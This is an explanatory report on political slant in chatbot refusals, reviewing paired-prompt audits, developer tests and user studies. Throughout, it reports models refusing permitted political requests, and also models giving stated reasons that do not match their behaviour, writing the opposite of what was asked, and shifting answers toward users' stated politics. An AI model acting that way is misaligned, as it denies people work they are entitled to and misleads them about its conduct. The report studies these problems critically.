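# Perceived political partisanship of AI refusals and trust in AI safety

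## Refusals, political slant and the meanings of "AI safety"

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refuse some requests. Most users would expect them to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but chatbots have also refused to write jokes about politicians and arguments on contested issues. Some users, particularly in the United States, take such refusals as a sign that the system favours their opponents. Developers commonly describe the rules behind refusals as safety measures, but "AI safety" is also the name of a much wider body of work on whether advanced AI might escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. A person who comes to see chatbot "safety" as political censorship might therefore judge the wider work the same way, including the parts that have nothing to do with politics.

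No study appears to have tested that possibility as a whole. Researchers have studied parts of it, mostly with American participants, and they use words like "refusal", "bias" and "safety" in different ways, so the terms need clarifying first.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response in which a model declines all or part of a request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. Its auditing system sends several models the same Wikipedia pages on social issues every two weeks and records which pages the models will not repeat.

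In a full refusal, the user gets none of what they asked for. In a partial refusal, they get some of it, such as a speech for a candidate without the requested paragraph attacking the opponent. Other answers deliver everything but add warnings. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and gets a list of ethical questions to consider first, which OpenAI counts as a fault. A full answer with a lecture attached is not a refusal, so a count of refusals would miss it, but if only one party's supporters got the lecture, they would have a fair complaint.

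In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The models complied fully 17% of the time, complied partly 4% of the time, and did not do what the user asked 77% of the time. A filter blocked the remaining 2% or so of exchanges. The researchers classified each response by its content, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. Dai and colleagues also found that some responses replace or cut the requested text without telling the user, which makes a refusal easy to overlook.

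### Where refusals come from

Refusals have at least four sources, and the most visible is written policy. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) allowed the model to write a persuasive speech for a candidate because the speech addresses a broad audience. It prohibited a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and posts meant to stir anti-government feeling among British 18-to-25-year-olds. The distinction is between broad and targeted persuasion, regardless of party. Separate usage policies, which bind the people who use the product, prohibited political campaigning and the mass production of political messages.

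OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier revision, that it meant the section on limits to cover every reason its models should refuse. That gives a usable test for over-refusal, declining a request that the developer's own rules allow. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced the 2025 text with a version built around five values, including harm minimization and human agency. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

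Written rules have no effect until a model is trained to follow them. Developers typically train a model on example conversations, some of which contain refusals. They then have human raters or another model compare alternative answers, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. A model can end up declining to write poems about a particular senator even if nobody wrote a rule against them. If raters marked down harsh jokes about one politician slightly more often than harsh jokes about another, the model could learn the difference without anyone intending it.

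Developers admit that their models don't always follow the rules written for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several causes: training lags behind changes to the rules, it can teach the wrong thing by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answer for a reason that fails elsewhere. *SpecEval* (2025) measured adherence in 16 models from six developers. With a model from the same company as judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% adherence to its developer's published principles, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and a company's own model is a questionable judge of its other models, but the lower scores are in an area that bears directly on perceived partisanship.

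A third source is the system prompt, instructions that the company or an app developer places before the conversation and that users usually cannot see. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits that remain. Developers still have considerable freedom. Under the 2025 rules, a developer could instruct the model to argue as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know.

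Finally, companies run separate filters over requests and answers. According to Dai and colleagues, a ChatGPT user appears to see an answer only if the model produces it and OpenAI's moderation filter lets it through. The filter has categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, but none for political parties. It flagged a biographical passage about Joe Biden's family as violent because the passage described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. A reader who knew only that the filter had flagged a passage about a Democratic president could easily mistake this for political bias.

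The user sees a refusal and perhaps a stated reason, which may not be the actual cause. For example, GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the Wikipedia page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China on the grounds that the text was too long and complex, but Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 instances in which it had repeated longer articles.

### Slant, uneven refusals and what users see

Political slant is a model's systematic tendency to favour one political side in its outputs. A model can be slanted without refusing anything. For example, it might answer every question about taxes but always give better arguments for one party's position.

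Researchers test for uneven refusals with paired prompts, which send a model the same request from two opposing political viewpoints. The refusal gap is the refusal rate for one side's requests minus the rate for the other side's matched requests. If a model declined 12% of requests from conservatives and 7% of the matched requests from liberals, the gap would be five percentage points. A one-sided refusal is a single pair in which the model declines one request and fulfils the other. A model that declined every political request would have a refusal gap of zero, but OpenAI would not call it neutral. The company's 2025 rules treat avoiding a divisive topic as an agenda in itself, on the grounds that silence supports the prevailing account.

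Perceived slant is the slant that users report seeing, regardless of what an audit of the outputs finds. It can be larger or smaller than the actual slant. Users rarely see how a model responds to matching requests from both political sides, and they have no reason to notice a slant that agrees with them.

Refusals of dangerous requests, such as help with growing a pathogen or building an explosive, are different. They rest on a judgement about physical harm, and a liberal and a conservative who ask for the same instructions should get the same answer. But a model learns to decline the pathogen request and the poem through similar training, and it may use much the same wording for each.

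### What people mean by "AI safety"

Most people probably take "safety" in a chatbot to mean content safeguards, the rules, training and filters that determine what it will not produce. Researchers more often mean the study of loss of control, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it, and of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design. Governments have used the word for public bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. Campaigners and legislators use it for regulation, such as laws that require developers to test their models or report serious incidents. "AI safety work" is a convenient term for all the research, testing, institutions and rules meant to prevent serious harm from AI, including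 content safeguards.

Inside a company, these activities have separate names. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework for risks from the most advanced capabilities, the Model Spec for everyday behaviour, and separate monitoring and enforcement, and it says that "safety is much more than model behavior". These distinctions are less clear to outsiders. The company published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* under the heading "Safety", though the Model Spec has also dealt with tone and political balance. When GPT-5 would not repeat certain Wikipedia pages, Dai and colleagues sometimes received an API error message stating that OpenAI had limited access "for safety reasons".

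A transfer of distrust could begin here, with distrust of one product or decision spreading to a wider field or institution. Many people have had a chatbot refuse a request, but few have read a safety evaluation or could name a testing body. It would be natural for someone who knows "AI safety" only through refusals to judge the rest of it by them. This is not wholly unreasonable, since some of the companies that write the refusal rules also fund research on catastrophic risk, and poor judgement in one area is at least weak evidence about judgement in the other.

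On the other hand, people cope with ambiguous words all the time. Someone can resent workplace safety posters and still want engineers to inspect bridges. Similarly, a person annoyed that a chatbot refused to write a political joke may be content for it to withhold instructions for making nerve agents, and may never connect the two refusals.

### The claim in four links

Put as a chain of causes, the claim is this:

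1. Refusals fall unevenly on the political sides, or look as though they do.
2. Users read the unevenness as partisan.
3. That reading lowers their trust in the chatbot or in AI.
4. The distrust reaches AI safety work.

A hypothetical user, Dana, asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about a senator she cannot stand. The chatbot says it would rather not mock an individual politician and offers a poem about Congress instead. Dana then sees a post with a poem by the same chatbot that makes fun of the senator's rival, whom she admires. She decides that the company has taken a side and stops trusting the chatbot about the news. Months later, a pollster asks her whether the government should fund a body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She says no, because she assumes that "safety" means the kind of partisan refusal she thinks she saw. Real disputes over such uneven refusals have reached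 national politicians.

The refusal was an over-refusal under OpenAI's 2025 rules, which allowed mockery at a user's explicit request and political writing for a broad audience. But Dana cannot tell from two poems whether it was partisan. The stranger may have worded the request differently, or used an app with other hidden instructions. The difference could also be chance, because models do not respond identically every time. Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the page on anti-abortion movements 100 times and got 75 refusals. If an even-handed model declines each of two mirror-image requests independently with probability *p*, it will decline exactly one of them with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 37.5% of pairs at *p* = 0.75 and 18% at *p* = 0.1, although the true refusal gap is zero. With enough users, an unbiased model will therefore produce many pairs of responses that look like proof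 of bias.

Evidence for the first link therefore has to come from many paired prompts, each run repeatedly on current models. To test the "or look as though they do" part of that link, researchers would also need to know which refusals people see, since people are more likely to screenshot a refusal that makes them angry.

An audit can't test the second link, which concerns how readers react. The natural test is an experiment that shows people the same refusal, randomly varies which politician it protects and what reason the chatbot gives, and asks how they interpret it. The reason may matter a good deal. Li and colleagues found that 70% of the refusals in their sample cited ethics and only 6% cited the developer's policy, and Dana might well take "that would be wrong" more personally than "I'm not permitted to". However, Li and colleagues did not test how users react, and they studied harmful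 requests rather than political ones such as poems about senators.

Testing the third link requires measuring trust among people who have seen an apparently partisan refusal and among a comparison group who have not. The measures should separate trust in the chatbot, the company and AI as a whole. If Dana moves to a competitor whose politics she likes better, her distrust is limited to that product and the chain goes no further.

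The fourth link requires the most evidence. Researchers would have to ask the same participants separate questions about safety research, testing bodies and regulation, because the effects could point in different directions. Someone who thinks a technology company is manipulating political speech may want more regulation of it. An ordinary poll cannot establish the link either, since party loyalty could cause both the anger at refusals and the view of regulation. Many people may also get their opinion from an elite cue, a statement by a politician or other public figure that followers use to form their own view. A voter who hears a trusted senator call AI safety a cover for censorship can give the pollster the same answer as Dana without ever having used a chatbot.

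## Whether refusals fall more heavily on one political side

Even an unbiased model will produce some one-sided refusals by chance, so a tester has to count refusals over many pairs of requests to find out whether a model declines one side more often.

### Counting refusals in pairs

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 pairs of requests. Each pair has a right-leaning request and a left-leaning counterpart, such as an essay against stricter gun laws and an essay for them. The results for two hypothetical models might look like this:

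| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Declines both requests | 30 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Declines only the right-leaning request | 40 pairs | 25 pairs |
| Declines only the left-leaning request | 10 pairs | 25 pairs |
| Refusal rate, right-leaning requests | 7% | 5.5% |
| Refusal rate, left-leaning requests | 4% | 5.5% |
| Average refusal rate | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Refusal gap | 3 points | 0 |

Model A declined 70 right-leaning requests (30 + 40) and 40 left-leaning ones (30 + 10), so its refusal gap is three percentage points against the right. Model B has no gap. Both models have the same average refusal rate, so a company that published only the average would hide this difference from readers. Both also produced 50 one-sided refusals, enough for critics to post many screenshots of unequal treatment from either model.

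The 30 pairs in which the model declined both requests cancel out when the tester subtracts one refusal rate from the other, so only the one-sided refusals give evidence about direction. If the model were even-handed, each of these would be equally likely to fall on the right or the left, like a coin toss. Fifty tosses would split 40 to 10 or more unevenly less than once in 10,000 tries. A test with only 100 pairs and the same proportions would have five one-sided refusals, split 4 to 1, and five tosses split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. A test that small can easily miss a three-point gap or show one that isn't there.

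If the two sides' refusal rates average *r*, the gap between them can be at most 2*r*, which happens when every refusal falls on one side. A model with an average of 5% could have a gap anywhere from zero to ten percentage points.

Choosing the pairs also takes judgement. An essay for stricter gun laws has an obvious opposite, but a joke about a candidate's age does not if the opponent is 30 years younger. A tester who pairs harsh right-leaning requests with mild left-leaning ones may find a gap in refusal rates even when the model is even-handed.

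### Even rules with uneven results

A model can also apply one rule identically to everyone and still refuse one side more. Suppose a developer tells its model to refuse to write any personal attacks on serving federal officials. While a Democrat is president, conservatives will probably ask for more of these attacks than liberals. If 10% of conservatives' requests and 4% of liberals' requests break the rule, conservatives will be refused two and a half times as often. If a Republican then becomes president, the figures may reverse.

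A paired-prompt test would show no gap in this model, because the tester sends equal numbers of requests to attack each party's officials. A count of refusals in real conversations would show a gap of six points. Both results would be correct, because the paired test measures whether the model treats similar requests alike, while the count measures how often each side's users are refused. Researchers have had a similar argument about account suspensions on social media.

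Applying a rule evenly does not show that the rule itself is fair. A developer could write a rule knowing which side would break it more often. Few people would object to a ban on bomb-making instructions because one side broke it more often. Rules on contested vocabulary or disputed medical claims are more difficult, because people on one side may reject the reasons for the rule, and a paired test can't settle that disagreement.

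### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired-prompt test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models' answers on whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether it refused.

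Grok 4 refused almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 5%, and Llama 4 Maverick 9%, the highest rate of the six models. Anthropic published these as overall rates, equivalent to the 5.5% in the table above, so they don't show whether one political side was refused more often. The gap between the sides could be at most 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18 for Llama 4 Maverick.

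Even-handedness scores provide a little evidence on this, since a one-sided refusal should lower them. Llama 4 scored 66%, while the two Claude models scored 94% and 95%. But a model can also lose marks by writing a detailed essay for one side and a few bullet points for the other, and the score doesn't show which side was favored.

The comparison between companies is rough, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no system prompt. Anthropic also used its own model as the grader, although GPT-5's refusal scores correlated fairly well with Claude's (0.82). According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed mostly over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do the task, for instance because it only said that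 the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs down, and a user who asked for an essay and got that answer would probably agree with Claude.

OpenAI took a different approach in a post a month earlier. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative question. A grading model then scores the answers on five "axes" of bias:

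1. **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's political viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
2. **User escalation:** the answer echoes and amplifies the user's political stance.
3. **Personal political expression:** the model presents a political opinion as its own.
4. **Asymmetric coverage:** the answer stresses one legitimate perspective and neglects others, although the user did not ask for one side only.
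5. **Political refusals:** the model declines a political question without a valid justification under the Model Spec.

OpenAI reported that political refusals were rare, but did not give separate rates for each side. Its definition of a political refusal also excludes any refusal that the Model Spec allows, so the score measures only over-refusal. If a permitted kind of refusal fell mostly on conservatives, the score would not reflect it.

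OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than charged conservative prompts did. That result is for the overall bias score, to which refusals contributed little, so the models could still have refused either side's prompts slightly more often.

The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred dealt with politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

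### How much refusals vary with the task and the date

Several independent audits have measured how readily chatbots handle controversial material in general. They are less useful for finding a partisan gap in refusals, but they show how unstable refusal rates are.

AI Watchman, the monitoring system that Dai and colleagues built around Wikipedia pages, covers 421 social issues and 3,121 pages. In 2025, GPT-5 refused to repeat 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. GPT-4.1 refused pages on American political figures more than any other category, with Joe Biden first, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. That order is weak evidence of partisan bias, because GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals and nobody had matched the pages for length. It is also open to opposite readings, since a Republican might say that the model was shielding Biden from scrutiny and a Democrat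 that it was suppressing information about him.

Refusal rates also changed without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, as Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication. Dai and colleagues could only speculate about whether the bill and the rise were connected, and the rise came from two pages. Still, a test for a refusal gap on abortion might have given different results in August and September.

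Refusals also depend on the kind of task. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), most of them at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post. Refusals were less common than in a similar exercise in 2024. However, 64 prompts are too few to detect a modest gap between left and right, because if half leaned each way, a single refusal would change one side's refusal rate by about three percentage points.

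Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also quote Meta's own figures, according to which Llama 4 refuses fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Anthropic measured 9% for a Llama 4 model. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because Meta and Anthropic used different prompts and may have defined refusal differently. A model's refusal rate means little unless it is reported along with who tested the model and which prompts they used.

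Models can also write the opposite of what a user asked for, which is worse than refusing. According to The Future of Free Speech's *New Report* (2025), a press release, researchers at Princeton asked models for social media posts opposing a view, and some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. A simple count of refusals would treat those posts as compliance.

SpeechMap, an older test built by a developer who goes by xlr8harder, sorts answers into complete, evasive and refused, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*. All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test* reports that xAI's Grok 3 answered 96.2% of the prompts, against an average of 71.3% across models, though those models are long out of date. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports that 10.5% of models would argue for outlawing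 Judaism and 16.1% for outlawing Hinduism. It also notes that SpeechMap did not claim to prove that AI companies suppress conservative views.

### Refusals to criticise governments

The best evidence that models refuse unevenly on political subjects concerns differences between countries. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on what people may post, sent ten models requests about the leaders and institutions of ten places (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

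The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. When it asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of the time for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. Refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups for requests to give an opinion (41% for both) or to justify or depict violence (more than 90% regardless of the target).

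Models varied widely around the average of 34%. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers and limericks. GPT-5.2 refused at similar rates for permissive places (23%) and restrictive ones (24%). Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% for permissive places and 30% for restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused 16% and 59%.

Some models also gave reasons that did not match their behaviour. Claude declined a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", but produced the flyer in all five attempts for Donald Trump and all five for King Charles. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) similarly opened by contrasting Trump and Charles with the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia and China.

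An American conservative could conclude from that news story that Claude will attack Trump but protect Xi Jinping, which accurately describes these tests. The tests are weak evidence of partisanship, though, because Trump was the only American politician the Board named, so the audit doesn't show how often Claude would have declined a flyer against a leading Democrat. Claude also declined four of the five flyers against Lai Ching-te, the elected president of Taiwan, which suggests that general caution about sensitive places may explain more than sympathy for any government.

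The Board's figures also suggest that developers' tests may miss some refusal gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of Anthropic's political prompts but 16% of the Board's requests for critical material about permissive places. The Board used a generic system prompt while Anthropic used its own, and protest flyers seem to provoke more refusals than most political writing. A model might therefore have almost no refusal gap on essays but a large one on campaign material.

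A model can also look fair by refusing both sides. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave each of seven models 800 pairs of prompts about imaginary conflicts. Both prompts in a pair had the same facts, but the attacking and attacked countries were swapped. The models were asked to classify the attack under international law, rate its severity, or defend one of the two countries. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest bias score on pairs of rival or warring countries, partly because it refused both versions of many scenarios. It refused only one version in 3.8% of pairs.

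Two of Alibaba's Qwen models often dismissed the scenario as factually wrong for one country but accepted it for the other. This happened in 22.3% of pairs for the smaller model and 14.2% for the larger, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Like "I can't help with that", the reply "this did not happen" leaves the user without an analysis, but a search for standard refusal phrases would miss it.

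Abboud and colleagues also checked how much the responses changed when they reworded the opening sentence but kept the countries the same. The responses changed quite a lot, though less than when they swapped rival countries. Tests on American parties need the same control, because otherwise ordinary inconsistency can be mistaken for bias.

### Audits that discard refusals

Many studies of bias in language models leave out refusals. Researchers collect a model's answers about different groups and score the wording for hostility or stereotypes. An answer like "I can't assist with that request" has no wording worth scoring, so they often delete such answers before scoring the rest. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, November 2026) examined what is lost when refusals are deleted.

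Researchers asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set of prompts, they asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. In the other, they asked what action to take in matters such as housing assistance. Each set produced 360 responses. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. In the first set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. An auditor who followed the usual practice would have deleted all 154 refusals and missed this difference between the nationalities.

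Leaving the refusals in did not help when Kashif and colleagues tried it with seven scoring tools: two word lists, a classifier for toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. The tools either flagged nearly everything or treated a polite refusal as an unbiased answer. The second error made the group that the model refused more often appear to suffer less bias.

Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 questions about Democrats and 100 matching questions about Republicans. The model answers all the questions about Democrats, and 20 of the answers contain an insult. It refuses 50 of the questions about Republicans, and 10 of its 50 answers contain an insult. If the auditor deletes the refusals, the insult rate is 20% for both parties and the model looks even-handed. If the auditor counts the refusals as answers without insults, the rate is 20% for Democrats and 10% for Republicans,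 so the model seems to treat Republicans better even though it refused half the questions about them.

The real scores moved in the same direction. By one of the word lists, Bias-Lexicon, the answers to the first set were 2.16 times as biased against North Koreans as against Americans. Adding the refusals reduced this ratio to 1.95. With Mistral as the judge, it fell from 4.96 to 3.78. The other word list, HurtLex, showed more bias against North Koreans once refusals were included, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t". HurtLex contains "can", so every refusal counted as hurtful. When the researchers removed that entry, the effect disappeared.

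Kashif and colleagues argue that a better judge would not solve the problem, because the unfairness appears only when someone compares how often the model refuses for each group. A refusal about a North Korean can be as courteous as one about an American. They recommend that audits report each group's refusal rate alongside the bias score for the answers, with a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer and then comply.

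Errors in counting refusals can change the result. Twenty of Llama's refusals spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and a filter that matched only the straight one missed them. This lowered the refusal ratio between the nationalities in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

This experiment can't show how common the problem is, because all the refusals came from one small model and North Korea may trigger refusals because of sanctions. But the same problem could arise in comparing any two groups. If a study finds that a model is equally polite about Democrats and Republicans but doesn't report refusals by party, it may have excluded evidence of unequal treatment before the analysis.

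### Conservative and liberal users

The nearest thing to a measured difference between left and right in recent models comes from an experiment that varied the user instead of the request. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, wrote 2,700 invented user biographies and attached them to questions from election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. The biographies varied in race, gender, age, education and stated ideology, and the models had to answer on a five-point scale. Three models had a clear difference in refusals by ideology:

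| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

These gaps are large, between 9 and 13 points, and all disadvantage conservatives. In both Llama models, the gap appeared on every topic. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no clear gap, with overall refusal rates of 2.4% and 5.4%. Other companies' open-weight models that completed this part of the study refused less than 1% of the time.

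Gemini, however, often wrote a general overview of the issue without giving a rating. Even after repeated attempts, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had no usable answer for 47% of the conservative prompts and 37% of the liberal ones. If these overviews count as partial refusals, Gemini has a gap of about ten points as well.

The three models in the table follow different patterns. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so the gap between conservatives and liberals comes mostly from its answering liberals unusually often. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, which suggests that it became more cautious when users stated any political identity, especially a conservative one. Its refusals were concentrated on abortion, where it declined 72% of the time.

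These figures do not apply directly to ordinary use in America, because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues pooled the three countries and asked for the model's own position on contested issues. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid taking sides on such questions, so it may have intended many of Haiku's refusals, but presumably not the difference between conservatives and liberals. Most people also do not start by telling a chatbot their ideology, race and level of education, although a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations may already have this information.

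Users who say they are conservative may also get answers closer to their own views. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the user said about themselves. On the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views 70–77% of the time when the user gave no identity, and 14–43% of the time when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat moved the answers only slightly to the left, and the shift for conservatives was on average about eight times as large. This may be partly because the default answers were already so far left that they had little room to move further.

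Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models who was probably asking the questions. In 94% of responses, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer the unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the answer Democrats prefer in 75% of cases. A recognizable test may therefore measure how a model treats someone it takes for an academic. The experiment covered answers, not refusals, so it is unclear whether refusals also change with who the user appears to be. If they do, paired prompts from an anonymous user could miss a gap in refusals that conservative users encounter.

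In American politics, some recent models decline more often when the user claims to be conservative, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found no model with a clear gap in the other direction. The two developers' posts do not settle the separate question of whether chatbots decline right-leaning requests more often than matching left-leaning ones. Anthropic's averages are compatible with no gap, or with a gap of several points against either side. To measure this, an outsider could run Anthropic's public prompts and grading instructions on a current model and publish how many pairs the model declined on both sides, only on the right, and only on the left.

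## How users come to read a refusal as partisan

A user usually sees one refusal and has to guess what caused it, without the hundreds of paired requests an auditor can compare. To conclude that "this chatbot is on the other side", the user wonders about the motive for the refusal, compares the case with others and settles on an explanation. Researchers know a fair amount about how much people dislike refusals, but much less about what people think causes them.

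### People dislike refusals, political or not

Much of users' irritation at refusals is unrelated to politics. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a request, see answers from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When the other model answered the question, ethical refusals won 4%.

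The models that refuse most might also be worse in other ways, so Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for the length and wording of the answers. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21.

Users were somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the request and 7% when it did not. They won 15% of the time when the request was about illegal activity. But 70% of ethical refusals were responses to requests the filter did not flag, such as light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The filter probably would not flag a request for a satirical poem about a senator either, though Pasch did not analyse political requests separately.

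A vote in Chatbot Arena also doesn't show why the user cast it. One person may have found the refusal insulting, while another just wanted the answer.

People may even prefer a wrong answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with a correct answer, a false answer or a refusal to each question. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four. Participants recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

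Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5. Some participants were also given a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough information or that it had found conflicting information. These explanations raised the score to 1.9 among people who saw two refusals. Among people who saw four, explained refusals scored 1.4, an improvement small enough that it could be due to chance.

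The refusals had no clear effect on how participants rated the system as a whole, including how trustworthy and competent it seemed. The exception was people with a strong preference for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher. It seems that most people can be annoyed by a refusal without thinking much worse of the chatbot.

Nahar and colleagues deliberately left out politics and other polarizing subjects, and the refusals they studied were about uncertainty, so their results are only weak reassurance about political refusals. People might suspect a partisan motive if a chatbot said it had found conflicting information about voter fraud, though few would if the subject were a point of biology.

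### Guessing at the motive

Dana, the hypothetical user whose chatbot would not mock a senator, has to guess the reason mainly from what the chatbot said. The company may be afraid of bad publicity, it may have a rule against mocking any politician, or someone there may like the senator.

Li and colleagues classify the reasons models give for refusing by where they place responsibility. "I don't have access to that" places it with the model's abilities, "my guidelines don't allow that" with the company, and "that would be harmful" with the user, for having asked. Most of the refusals they collected were of the last kind, including 92% of those from Claude Opus 4.6.

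Refusals have also become less apologetic. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4%. None of the 16 models in the main sample softened a refusal with a hedge such as "I'm not sure I should". But they often offered to help with something else (55% of refusals) or provided an alternative (39%).

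Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, examined the moral language of refusals more closely. The chatbots tended to start apologetically and then advise users about what was "important" and "not appropriate". If Li and colleagues are right about the trend, newer models have mostly dropped the apologetic opening.

The reason a chatbot gives for refusing matters more for political requests than for dangerous ones. Almost everyone agrees that helping someone build a bomb is wrong, so a chatbot that gives this reason doesn't sound partisan. But Americans disagree, partly along party lines, about whether a joke about immigration is cruel. A chatbot that declines to write the joke because it "demeans immigrants" is making a moral judgment that many conservatives reject. If it says instead that it doesn't write jokes about any political issue, they have less to object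 to, although they may find the rule silly.

That argument is inferred from the wording of refusals, not from readers' reactions. Pasch's finding that users penalize ethical refusals more than technical ones fits the argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Users may accept that a model can't look up today's gold price, but believe it could easily produce what an ethical refusal withholds.

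In an early experiment on the style of refusals, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (*As an AI language model, I cannot*, 2024) found that brief refusals with no reason frustrated people most. People generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment in which 480 Americans each judged eight responses. The requests sounded neutral, but the researchers gave participants a motive to imagine. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might imagine wanting them for a light-hearted coffee-table book or wanting to offend people. Each response was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, full help, or "partial compliance", a vague answer that left out the specifics without admitting that it was refusing.

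Participants liked full help best, even when their imagined motive was malicious. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Whether the response matched participants' expectations mattered most, and the motive made almost no difference.

The style of the response also influenced what participants considered ethically appropriate. People apparently base their view of what a chatbot should refuse partly on what it does refuse. This could help developers if users come to accept a rule because they encounter it repeatedly.

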